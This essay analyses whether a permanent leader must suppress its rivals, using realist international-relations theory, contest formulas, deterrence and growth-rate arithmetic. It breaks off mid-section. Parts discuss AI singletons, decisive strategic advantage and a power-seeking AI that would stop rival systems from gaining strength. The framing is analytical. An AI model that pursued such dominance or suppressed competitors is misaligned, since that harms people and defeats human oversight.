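# Relative and Absolute Advantage: Does a Permanent Lead Require Holding Rivals Down?

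## The argument and the terms it uses

An actor's relative advantage is its strength compared with that of its rivals. Its absolute advantage is what it has or can do, whatever its rivals have. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states should care about relative or absolute advantage, and writers on artificial intelligence have more recently asked the same question about machines and the countries that build them.

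The distinction matters most for an actor that wants to stay the strongest indefinitely. Such an actor might be a protector, perhaps a world government or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), that wants only to keep the peace and has no wish to run anyone's life. To keep the peace, it has to be able to defeat whoever breaks it. But if the people under its protection prosper, as their factories build more factories and their researchers learn from the protector's own, the strongest of them come a little closer to matching it every year. Even if nobody has attacked or threatened anyone, the protector then seems to have no choice but to keep others poorer than they would otherwise become, because their growth by itself shrinks the lead on which the peace depends.

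Here, the leader is the actor now ahead, and a follower is any actor behind it that could come to threaten its position. A permanent lead is superiority that must hold with no end date, rather than only for the length of a war or treaty. Holding a rival down means deliberately keeping its resources, technology or growth below what they would otherwise be. This differs from outpacing a rival, which leaves the rival's own growth alone.

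### Ratio, gap and time lag

If a leader produces 200 units of output a year and a follower produces 100, the ratio (the leader's output divided by the follower's) is 2, and the gap (the leader's output minus the follower's) is 100 units. The time lag is how long ago the leader produced what the follower produces now. If the leader has been growing at 3 percent a year, the lag is a little over 23 years.

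These three measures need not move together, as ten years of growth are enough to show:

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 23 years |
| After ten years, both growing 3% | 269 | 134 | 2.0 | 134 | 23 years |
| After ten years, leader growing 3%, follower 5% | 269 | 163 | 1.65 | 106 | 17 years |

When both grow at the same rate, the ratio and the lag stay constant and the gap widens. When the follower grows faster, the gap can still widen for a while. In this example, it peaks at about year ten, when the ratio has already fallen by a sixth, and the follower draws level after about 36 years. For the first decade, someone who watched only the gap would think the leader was pulling away. The lag also depends on the leader's growth rate. If both actors had long been growing at 6 percent, a ratio of 2 would correspond to a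 lag of only 12 years.

Different authors use different measures. The research group Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) mainly uses ratios and shares, and notes that an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, convert everything, including computing power and material resources, into time.

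In the table's middle row, the leader produces a third more than before, but it has gained nothing in relative terms if relative advantage is measured by the ratio. An actor sometimes has to choose between absolute and relative gains. Forethought gives the example of a United States that leads in AI and forbids its companies to sell certain new technologies abroad. The ban would make American output smaller than it might otherwise be, but it would increase the American share of future world output because other countries could no longer buy those technologies and learn from them.

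Relative advantage and absolute advantage have different meanings here than in trade theory. In trade theory, a country has an absolute advantage in wine if it can make wine with fewer inputs than another country can, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make wine than the other country does. Comparative advantage explains why a country that is worse at making everything still gains from trade. It does not indicate who would win a fight, which is what relative advantage is about here.

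### Singletons and decisive advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for a world with a permanent leader, a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition includes a comparison with rivals, so a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of it, however much it controlled at home.

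Very different arrangements fit this definition. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. He also includes arrangements with no ruler in the ordinary sense, such as a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it, or a set of advanced cultures that all come to hold the same basic values. All of them can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and a scramble for space. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not end up in a singleton, but he does not assume that this would be good. If a singleton goes bad, no neighbouring society remains to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

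A decisive strategic advantage is a possible route to that position. Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted by Forethought. The advantage needed can change over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

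A decisive strategic advantage is an opportunity that exists at some moment, and an actor can have one without ever becoming a singleton, which has to last. Readers of Bostrom's book looked for precedents in the online reading group discussion under *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014). One suggested the first years of the atomic bomb, when the United States might have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its stock and gone on to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Whoever is right, the United States did not try, and its monopoly ended in 1949.

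Other papers use related but narrower terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the assumption that superintelligence would give a state a "decisive military advantage", and argues that the same assumption implies that a race to build it would be extremely dangerous. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines a leader as having such an advantage when feedback between its technology, its use of that technology and its investment keeps widening its lead, however large or small that lead is.

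Bostrom connects a decisive lead with a lasting one. He writes that an agency that had gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its better technology to keep everyone else behind, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". He says only that the agency could do this, and the qualification about security suggests something narrower than keeping rivals poor, since an agency could stop a rival from building a particular weapon without stopping it from getting rich.

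He also says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not feel like an empire. A superintelligent machine acting as the singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be "virtually undetectable" in daily life. It might even increase the diversity of those living under it, if that served its goals.

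Supremacy and diversity are in tension here, because once a singleton exists, its potential rivals exist within it. This tension came up in a discussion that KatjaGrace opened in the same reading group. One participant described a guardian AI that would let human development go on normally and block only existential catastrophes, meaning disasters that would destroy humanity or its prospects. Another had objected that an AI with such benign aims would still need strongly egoistic traits to remain superior to new AIs.

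### The argument as six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An actor's safety from its rivals depends on its relative power.
2. Rivals' resources and technology compound.
3. Followers tend to grow faster than the leader.
4. Any finite margin over them therefore runs out.
5. The lead must never run out.
6. Nothing but holding rivals down prevents it from running out.

So an actor that needs a permanent lead must hold its rivals down. This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from authors who were writing about different things. The political scientist John Mearsheimer comes closest to stating it in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), which argues that the United States should have slowed China's growth after the Cold War. His case rests on versions of premises 1, 2, 3 and 6, but it concerns two particular states over a few decades. The requirement that the lead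 be permanent comes from the literature on singletons, and Bostrom does not claim in his note on singletons that followers grow faster than leaders.

Premise 1 belongs to the realist school of international relations, which explains states' behaviour by their search for security in a world with no higher authority to protect them. In *Clash of the Titans* (2005), a debate between Brzezinski and Mearsheimer, Mearsheimer adds that every great power can hurt the others and that no state can be certain what another will want in future. He concludes that the best way to survive is to be as powerful as possible "relative to potential rivals", since rivals are less tempted to attack a stronger state. The premise would fail only if some absolute level of strength kept an actor safe however strong its rivals became. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, leaned towards this view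 when he replied that nuclear weapons had altered power politics.

Resources compound when each year's growth enlarges the base for the next year's growth. Mearsheimer relies on this when he projects future military strength from population and wealth. In 2021 China had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70 percent as wealthy. He calculates that if China had half the American income per head in 2050, it would be 1.8 times as wealthy as the United States. Premise 2 would be false if rivals' gains came in fixed amounts or stopped producing further gains.

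Premise 3 rests on catch-up growth, in which a follower adopts what the leader had to discover. Forethought cites Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, makes the same point about AI research projects. Even if a leading team keeps its methods secret, other teams may need less time to rework something they know is possible than the leader needs to explore the unknown. The premise is false if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its followers. Sytsma treats that as an open question, contrasting the view that imitation erodes leads with the view that AI could let a leader entrench itself. Forethought asks whether one country could simply outgrow all the others.

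Premise 4 is inferred from the two premises before it, and the 36 years in the numerical example illustrate it. The inference fails if followers lose their extra speed as they draw near, because they could then keep approaching the leader without ever passing it. The pattern was observed long ago. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, credits Thucydides with the idea that uneven growth of power among states drives international relations. In Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta, refugees swelled the Athenian population, the crowded city turned to trade and colonies, and its naval and financial power grew while conservative Sparta fell behind. He expected the pattern of a dominant state and a rising challenger to recur forever.

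Unlike the earlier premises, premise 5 is about what the leader needs rather than how the world grows. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes this premise, since an agency that will one day face a threat it cannot prevent is not a singleton. He thinks that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. States have voiced a similar ambition in vaguer terms. In his exchange with Brzezinski, Mearsheimer recalls that the first Bush administration declared in 1991 that the United States was the most powerful state in the world and planned to remain so, and that the National Security Strategy of 2002 repeated the message. Neither statement gave an end date. The premise would be false of any protector that needed its superiority only for a limited time, for instance until a dangerous transition was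 over.

On premise 6, the sources more often explain why a leader would want to suppress rivals than show that it must. *Paths to singleton* assumes that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin from the "natural first thought" that a power-seeking AI strong enough to shape the future would use its strength to stop other systems from gaining as much, and they model attack and defence times to see when it would succeed. Neither text shows that a leader has no other way to stay ahead. Mearsheimer argues that the United States should have restricted trade and technology exports to China and also spent heavily on its own research to keep its lead. He concedes that China would still have risen, but much later and to a weaker position. Premise 6 fails if the leader can keep its lead by its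 own growth, by taking resources that nobody yet owns, or by some arrangement that keeps a richer rival from becoming dangerous.

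## What it means to say that power is relative

Premise 1 makes an actor's safety depend on its relative power but does not specify how to measure that power. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, discusses Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who gave realism its modern form. Waltz deduced from realist assumptions that each state will try to be "somewhat more powerful" than its potential rivals, because this gives it the best chance of survival, though no guarantee.

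Being somewhat more powerful could mean a higher ratio, such as twice as many tanks as a rival, or a larger gap, such as 500 more tanks. In some kinds of conflict neither measure matters much, because a rival with enough weapons can do terrible damage however many the leader has.

### From resources to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that turn two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, compare them with the production functions that describe a factory. Labour and machines work together in a factory, whereas a side's chance of winning a contest rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's. Economists apply the same formulas to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying.

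Let x be the leader's resources and y the rival's. The economist Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for political favours, used the ratio form, in which the leader's chance of winning is

p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m sets how much superior resources count. If m is close to zero, the outcome is almost random. As m grows towards infinity, the larger side becomes certain to win, however slight its advantage. This is the outcome in the combat equations Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

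Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the chance of winning might depend instead on the difference between the two sides' resources. His difference form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

where e is about 2.718 and k sets how much each extra unit counts. The two formulas can give very different answers when both sides grow:

| | Leader | Rival | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.1 |
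|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1 | 91% | 99% | 71% |
| Both double | 20 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| Both add 10 instead | 20 | 11 | 65% | 77% | 71% |

If both sides double their efforts, the leader's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio form and rises a good deal under the difference form. If both add the same amount, the leader's chance falls sharply under the ratio form and stays the same under the difference form. Jia and colleagues derive the ratio form from the property that multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number never changes the result, and the difference form from the equivalent property for addition.

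Under the difference form, a follower can grow faster than the leader for a while without making the leader less safe. In the earlier example, the leader grew at 3 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent, yet the gap widened from 100 to 106 units over ten years. With k at 0.01, the leader's chance of winning rises from 73 to 74 percent under the difference form. Under the ratio form with m at 1, it falls from 67 to 62 percent.

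The formulas also differ on when a rival's growth hurts the leader most. Suppose the leader has 10 units. Under the ratio form with m at 1, the rival's first unit takes 9 percentage points from the leader, while its tenth takes less than 3. Under the difference form, each unit takes more than the one before until the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer thought the difference form fit war better, because an army should gain most by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. He cites curves by the military historian Trevor Dupuy for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which are steepest near equality. The curves are slightly off centre, which Dupuy attributed to the better fighting quality of the German units.

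### Which form fits

Which formula fits depends on how luck affects the outcome. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, describe the usual models of conflict as having multiplicative noise and Hirshleifer's as having additive noise. Noise is multiplicative if, say, a bad plan wastes half of an army whatever its size. It is additive if a storm sinks twenty ships whether the fleet has fifty or five hundred. If both fleets grow by the same proportion, losing twenty ships matters less and the larger fleet wins more reliably, so such growth helps the leader under Hirshleifer's difference form. A bad plan still wastes half of a larger army, so growth does not reduce its effect.

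Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that keep working. He expected the difference form to fit where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing still keeps something. In the example above, a rival with no forces would have a 27 percent chance against a leader with 10 units. That makes little sense as a chance of defeating the leader, but p can also stand for a share of the prize. A nation that surrenders seldom loses everything, since the victor has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils.

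According to Jia and colleagues, the most widely used formulas are practically indistinguishable in the data. Researchers cannot observe effort directly, so they substitute troop numbers or casualties, and nobody knows how to add morale, intelligence and logistics to the total. Jia compared the formulas using American professional basketball, but even there he had to discard games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players.

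The ratio form seems the safer assumption for a lead that has to last through much growth. Under the difference form, equal growth is reassuring only if the effect of luck stays the same size while armies become ten or a hundred times larger. But commanders of larger forces can also lose more through a single mistake.

### Wealth, arms and the decision to fight

Both formulas use what each side commits to the contest, which can be much less than what it owns. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a short teaching summary, explains that states have to choose between spending their wealth on things like schools and health care and spending it on military technology. A rival's growing economy threatens the leader only to the extent that the rival could turn it into power.

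Hirshleifer worked out when each side would arm. Under the ratio form, two unarmed sides that share a prize equally cannot stay unarmed, because either could raise its share from half to everything with the smallest force. Under the difference form, a small force brings only a small gain, and both may prefer to stay unarmed. One side may also give up. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more at stake spends about 66 and takes 93 percent of the prize, while the other spends nothing and settles for 7 percent. A leader might therefore face a rich rival that does not care enough to compete, but it could not count on that forever, because the rival might come to care more and would still have the wealth to arm.

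A leader that would probably win a war can still be attacked. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models two states that bargain over territory and can fight instead of agreeing. Each compares what it has with what it could expect from a war, minus the cost of fighting. Suppose the leader holds 90 percent of the territory and the rival 10 percent, and a war would cost the rival as much as losing another 10 percent. If the rival values each share of territory equally, it gains from fighting only when its chance of winning is above 20 percent. Under the ratio form with m at 1, that happens when the leader is less than four times as strong. If the leader gives the rival another 10 percent of the territory, the rival gains from fighting only when the leader is less than about 2.3 times as strong.

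In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between each side's power and its share of the benefits. The risk is zero when power and benefits roughly match. It is greatest when power is very unequal, because a much stronger state demands more and the weaker one may resist. Some historical studies have found that peace is associated with equal power, while others have found that it is associated with one side's dominance.

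Powell's result weakens premise 1, because a leader can gain some safety from a stronger follower by making concessions. But his model has only two states, and their relative power never changes. A leader facing a rival that keeps growing would have to keep making concessions. It can share territory and income with the rival, but it cannot share supremacy without losing it.

### Enough weapons to do unacceptable harm

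Nuclear deterrence is the standard example of a conflict in which a rival needs only a fixed amount of strength. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes defence, which makes an attack too difficult to succeed, from deterrence, which threatens punishment so severe that the attack would not be worth it. A state that relies on deterrence may have no defences at all. It needs weapons that can survive a first strike, but only enough of them to do more harm than the attacker will accept.

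A state may need only a small number of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (Forsyth, 2012) estimates that one 300-kiloton bomb above Trafalgar Square on a workday would kill about 240,000 people instantly. A state with 100 weapons that lost half of them in a surprise attack could still strike back with about 50. Whether the attacker had 1,000 weapons or 10,000 would not matter unless the extra ones let it destroy more of the rival's weapons before they could be launched.

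Better weapons do not necessarily help the leader. Waltz contrasts missiles with battleships. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, the greater range and power of its guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships had to fight each other. Missiles do not fight other missiles, so an improved American missile left Soviet missiles as dangerous as before. Waltz makes an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence.

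*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of Waltz's later work, quotes him as saying that "force comparisons are irrelevant" once no state can be confident of disarming another. He thought even poor states could deny their rivals that confidence, since bombs are small enough to hide and move, and trucks or small boats could deliver them. *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2016) takes the opposing side, arguing that the United States needs more than a minimum deterrent. Waltz's conclusion depends on the rival's weapons surviving, so the leader's superiority matters again if it can find and destroy nearly all of them.

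Deterrence affects premise 1 in two ways. If a leader only wants to avoid attack, a secure nuclear force may be enough, and it need not care whether a rival's force is half or twice the size of its own. Brzezinski had something like this in mind when he told Mearsheimer that nuclear weapons had altered power politics. A singleton, however, must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, and a rival with the same kind of force is such a threat even if it never attacks, because it can destroy the singleton's cities.

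A rival whose arsenal keeps growing will eventually have enough warheads to do unacceptable damage, unless the leader's defences raise the number it needs. Suppose that five warheads reaching their targets would be more than the leader could accept. If the leader has no defences, a rival that loses half its force in a first strike needs 10 warheads. If the leader can intercept nine out of ten of those that survive, the rival needs 100. A tenfold increase in the rival's arsenal would therefore cancel out even these defences. Waltz notes that a nuclear-armed country may be tempted to destroy a hostile country's nuclear force while it is still new. The temptation makes sense if the chance will soon disappear.

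### How growth shifts the balance between attack and defence

The contest formulas above don't distinguish between attacking and defending. A leader needs to know whether a rival could conquer it, but a leader that keeps the peace by force also needs to know whether it could conquer the rival. The answers can change as the two sides grow, even if their relative strength stays the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how well an attacker does as both sides invest more, and show that the balance between attack and defence can change as investments grow. Earlier writers often described this balance as a single ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. Using a single ratio assumes that $6 million would overcome $2 million.

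In their model of a ground invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its own troops at a few points. Defenders have a local advantage, and only so many troops can usefully fit at one point. In the case that Garfinkel and Dafoe plot, the border has ten points and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. If one unit is the largest force that fits at a single point, their formula gives these results:

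| Defender's total force | Force that breaks through, attacker equally strong | Force that breaks through, attacker twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At first, larger armies on both sides help the attacker, which can send more troops through thinly held points. As the armies grow further, they help the defender, whose line has fewer weak spots. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker would lose a full unit overcoming that half unit, and only one attacking unit fits at each point, so nothing gets through however many troops wait behind. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the German invasion of France in 1940 might have gone differently if both sides had had twice the resources. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover the border with Belgium,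 partly because of its cost, and the German plan exploited the gap.

The table shows that when a leader is always twice as strong as its rival, neither can invade the other once both armies are large enough. A protector that keeps the peace by being able to defeat whoever breaks it would lose that ability, even though it was still twice as strong.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in cyberattacks that use software flaws unknown to the defender. In a system with ten flaws, where both sides search at random and the defender fixes whatever it finds, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Better search tools on both sides could therefore help attackers before they help defenders. The advantage shifts to the defender sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, and later if programmers keep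 adding new ones.

For defence to gain in the end, the defender has to be able to cover every way in, and the attack has to fail wherever the defender has full cover. Missile defence probably does not meet the requirement. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard model in which the number of missiles that hit a ship is, on average,

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. If P is one half and Q is 1, 30 interceptors against 10 missiles let through 1.25 missiles on average. With 300 interceptors against 100 missiles, the ratio is the same but an average of 12.5 get through. To bring that back to about one, the defender would need six or seven interceptors per missile instead of three.

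If a leader can accept only a fixed amount of damage, it must expand its missile defences faster than its rival expands its missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to stop every missile, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think a complete defence is more plausible with swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

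These are simple models with a single round of fighting, and growth also brings new weapons that change the formulas. If growth gradually moves the advantage from attackers to defenders, it may also make states worse off before it makes them better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states then need expensive arms to deter attacks and the wars that do happen are large. When attackers have a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. When defenders have a strong advantage, states can keep the peace with few arms.

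### The dispute over relative and absolute gains

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations debated a related question, whether states refuse deals that would benefit both sides. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly care about their own gains and that international institutions can help them cooperate. Realists replied that states also worry about who gains more, because the partner that gains more could later turn its gains into military or bargaining power. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that the institutionalists had misunderstood why a world without a central authority makes states reluctant to cooperate.

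Grieco put this into a formula, which Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, reproduces. With s for the state's sensitivity to relative gains, the value of a deal to the state is

U = V − s(W − V)

where V is its own gain and W is its partner's. Suppose a trade agreement would bring a leader 3 units and its rival 5. If s is 1, the deal is worth 1 unit to the leader and it should accept. If s is 2, the deal is worth minus 1 and it should refuse, although it would have ended up richer. The formula measures the difference between gains. Under the ratio form of a contest, a leader would have to judge the same deal by what each side already had. If it started with 100 units and its rival with 10, the deal would reduce its ratio from 10 to about 6.9. Even equal gains of 3 units each would reduce it to about 7.9.

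The dispute is about where s comes from. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) attributes the concern for relative gains to states' constraints rather than their preferences. States in his model want as much as possible for themselves and do not care how much others have. But if the losses from fighting are low enough for war to be worthwhile, a partner that gains more from a deal may use the advantage to attack. The state then turns the deal down, as if it cared about relative gains for their own sake. The same state accepts the deal if the losses would be too high for war to be worthwhile.

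Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this with how economists think about firms. A monopoly and a firm in a crowded market behave differently, but economists assume that both want to maximise profit. Miller adds that in a later article Powell accused both camps of confusing cause and effect, because how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the balance between attack and defence. He also objects to the repeated games that both camps used to study cooperation, because a player that loses one round can recover in the next, which a state eliminated by a rival cannot do.

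If Powell is right, how much a state needs relative advantage depends on how easily a rival could use its gains in a war. A leader with a secure nuclear deterrent could let others gain more from trade than a leader that feared invasion could. It still might not if it wanted supremacy as well as survival.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal questioned the realist argument on other grounds in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He agreed that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states, but found that it matters much less among several. Suppose one of three equal rival states can make a deal that would give it 3 units and its partner 5. It would fall 2 behind its partner but move 3 ahead of the state left out. If it refused, the other two might make the deal with each other, and it would fall behind both.

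Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realists' arguments, and that Powell had overlooked other reasons why states might care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. But he had already acknowledged that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. A leader with one serious rival is close to the two-state case, where Snidal's finding gives it little reassurance. Moving ahead of several weak states does not make up for falling behind the one state that could defeat it.

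### What each measure requires of a rival

If safety depends on the ratio, the leader has to limit the rival's growth rate. The rival can become far richer than the leader is today, as long as the leader grows at least as fast. Once the ratio has fallen to the lowest level the leader can accept, it is dangerous for the rival to grow any faster than the leader, even if the leader is still much stronger.

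If safety depends on the gap, the leader needs to stay only a fixed amount ahead, which becomes easier as both sides grow. Under the difference form with k at 0.1, a lead of 46 units gives the leader a 99 percent chance of winning, whether it has 100 units or 10,000. With 10,000 units, the leader would have that same chance even though the rival had more than 99 percent as many resources. That is hard to believe of real armies, which is another reason not to rely on the difference form over long periods.

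If a rival needs only enough strength to do unacceptable harm, the leader needs to limit the capability that could do it, such as the number of warheads that would get through. The leader's own growth does not raise that limit unless it pays for better defences or better ways of destroying the weapons first. A rival that stays below the limit could outgrow the leader in everything else, though its wealth would still worry the leader if it could quickly buy the missing weapons.

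## How long a lead lasts: growth rates, chance and many rivals

When safety depends on the ratio between the leader's strength and a follower's, the leader has to know how that ratio will change as well as how large it is today. Suppose the leader starts out R₀ times as strong, and the two grow at constant rates, gL for the leader and gF for the follower. After t years each side has multiplied its strength by e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives the new ratio:

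R(t) = R₀ × e^((gL − gF)t)

These are continuous rates, meaning that growth compounds at every moment rather than once a year. At a few percent a year, the two methods give nearly the same result.

Only the difference between the rates appears in the formula, so the ratio is the same whether both sides grow at 1 percent or both at 50 percent. The compounding of rivals' resources (premise 2) therefore harms a leader only if followers also grow faster than the leader (premise 3). The exception is a rival that needs only a fixed amount of strength, such as enough warheads to do unacceptable damage. A rival with a twentieth of that amount, growing at 5 percent a year, reaches it in 60 years however fast the leader grows.

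### The time to parity

If the follower grows faster, the ratio falls to 1 after

T = ln R₀ / (gF − gL)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result in years for several leads.

| Lead today | Follower 0.5 points faster | 1 point faster | 2 points faster | 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 139 | 69 | 35 | 14 |
| 10:1 | 461 | 230 | 115 | 46 |
| 100:1 | 921 | 461 | 230 | 92 |
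| 1,000:1 | 1,382 | 691 | 345 | 138 |

A tenfold lead lasts about 230 years against a follower growing one percentage point faster, and a hundredfold lead lasts about 461. Each further tenfold increase adds the same 230 years but requires ten times as much added strength as the one before. Slowing the follower is a much more efficient way to extend the lead. A leader with a 10:1 lead gains as much time from halving the difference in growth rates as from becoming ten times stronger overnight.

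The danger may begin well before parity. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a rival with a tenth of the territory gained from fighting once the leader was less than four times as strong. Dividing R₀ by a minimum ratio before taking the logarithm gives the time until the lead falls to that minimum. If the rival's growth rate is one percentage point higher, a 10:1 lead falls to 4:1 after 92 years, less than half the time the table gives for parity.

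When a lead is large, the gap can keep widening for centuries even if the follower grows faster. Suppose the leader has 10 units and grows at 3 percent a year, while the follower has 1 unit and grows at 4 percent. The gap rises from 9 units to about 1,055 over the first 201 years. It then shrinks to zero over the next 29 years, by which time both sides have 10,000 units.

If the leader has long grown at rate gL, its time lag over the follower is ln R / gL, where R is the ratio of leader to follower. For a 2:1 lead, the lag is 23 years at 3 percent growth and one year at 70 percent. If both sides began growing at 70 percent and the ratio stayed at 2, the follower would be no stronger relative to the leader, but the leader would be only a year ahead and would have much less time to notice a change and react.

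A fixed delay has the opposite effect. If a follower is always as strong as the leader was a year earlier, it has 97 percent of the leader's strength when growth is 3 percent, half when growth is 70 percent, and a tenth when growth is 230 percent. A leader therefore learns little about its own safety from hearing that a rival is "one year behind" unless it also knows how fast both are growing.

### Growth rates do not stay constant

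All these figures assume that today's growth rates will continue, and the historical record gives little reason to expect that. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared countries' growth in income per person across decades between 1950 and 2010. The correlation between adjacent decades was between 0.24 and 0.36, where 1 would mean that growth in one decade exactly predicted growth in the next and 0 that it predicted nothing. For decades separated by two others, the correlations were 0.15 and −0.02.

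Economists have often forgotten this. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook saw a substantial chance of the Soviet economy overtaking the American one by the 1980s, and that at the end of the 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting the world. They also show that China's output, about $9 trillion in 2013, would have reached $60 trillion by 2033 if the country had kept up its growth rate of the time, but only $36 trillion with growth of 7 percent.

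Their estimates imply that roughly three tenths of an unusual growth rate carries over into the next decade. Suppose a follower has grown five percentage points a year faster than the leader for ten years, and the leader is still ahead 10:1. If the follower kept growing that much faster, it would catch up in 46 years. If three tenths of the difference survives each decade, the follower grows 1.5 points faster in the next decade, 0.45 points faster in the one after, and so on, and the ratio settles at about 8:1.

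This weakens the step from premise 3 to premise 4, because even a long spell of faster growth by a follower does not show that the lead will run out. But the calculation assumes that both sides return to the same average rate. If followers have a lasting reason to grow faster, such as being able to copy the leader, part of the difference in growth rates will persist. The data also cover only income per person, but a state's strength depends on its population too.

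### A lead that rises and falls by chance

Even if neither side has a lasting advantage in growth, unexpected events change the ratio each decade, and their effects add up. A simple model treats the logarithm of the ratio as a random walk. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random amount whose typical size is σ, the volatility. If μ is 1 percent, the leader grows one percentage point faster per year on average. If μ is zero, the two grow equally fast on average, and the ratio changes only by chance.

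A volatility (σ) of 10 percent a year seems reasonable for countries. Pritchett and Summers found that growth has historically averaged 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percent. Assuming two countries' fortunes are independent, σ is about 9 percent if that standard deviation describes ten-year averages and about 13 percent if it describes twenty-year averages. Large, rich states probably vary less than the many small and poor countries in the sample. With σ at 10 percent and no drift, a 10:1 ratio has about a two-thirds chance of being between 4:1 and 27:1 after a century.

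If the ratio of a leader's strength to its follower's moves up or down by about 10 percent every year, a leader ten times as strong as its follower is 23 downward steps from parity. The leader is like the gambler in Columbia University's lecture notes *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, who starts with a few dollars, wins or loses one dollar on each bet, and stops only when the money runs out.

Let p be the chance of a step up and q the chance of a step down, and let h be the chance that the ratio ever falls one step below its present level. With chance q it does so at once. With chance p it first goes up, and then it has to fall two steps, which has a chance of h × h. So

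h = q + p × h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and q/p. If p is one half or less, h is 1, so the ratio is certain to fall one step and eventually all 23. If p is more than one half, h is q/p, and the chance of ever falling all 23 steps is q/p to the 23rd power. That chance is 10 percent if the probability of an upward step each year is 52.5 percent, and 1 percent if it is 55 percent.

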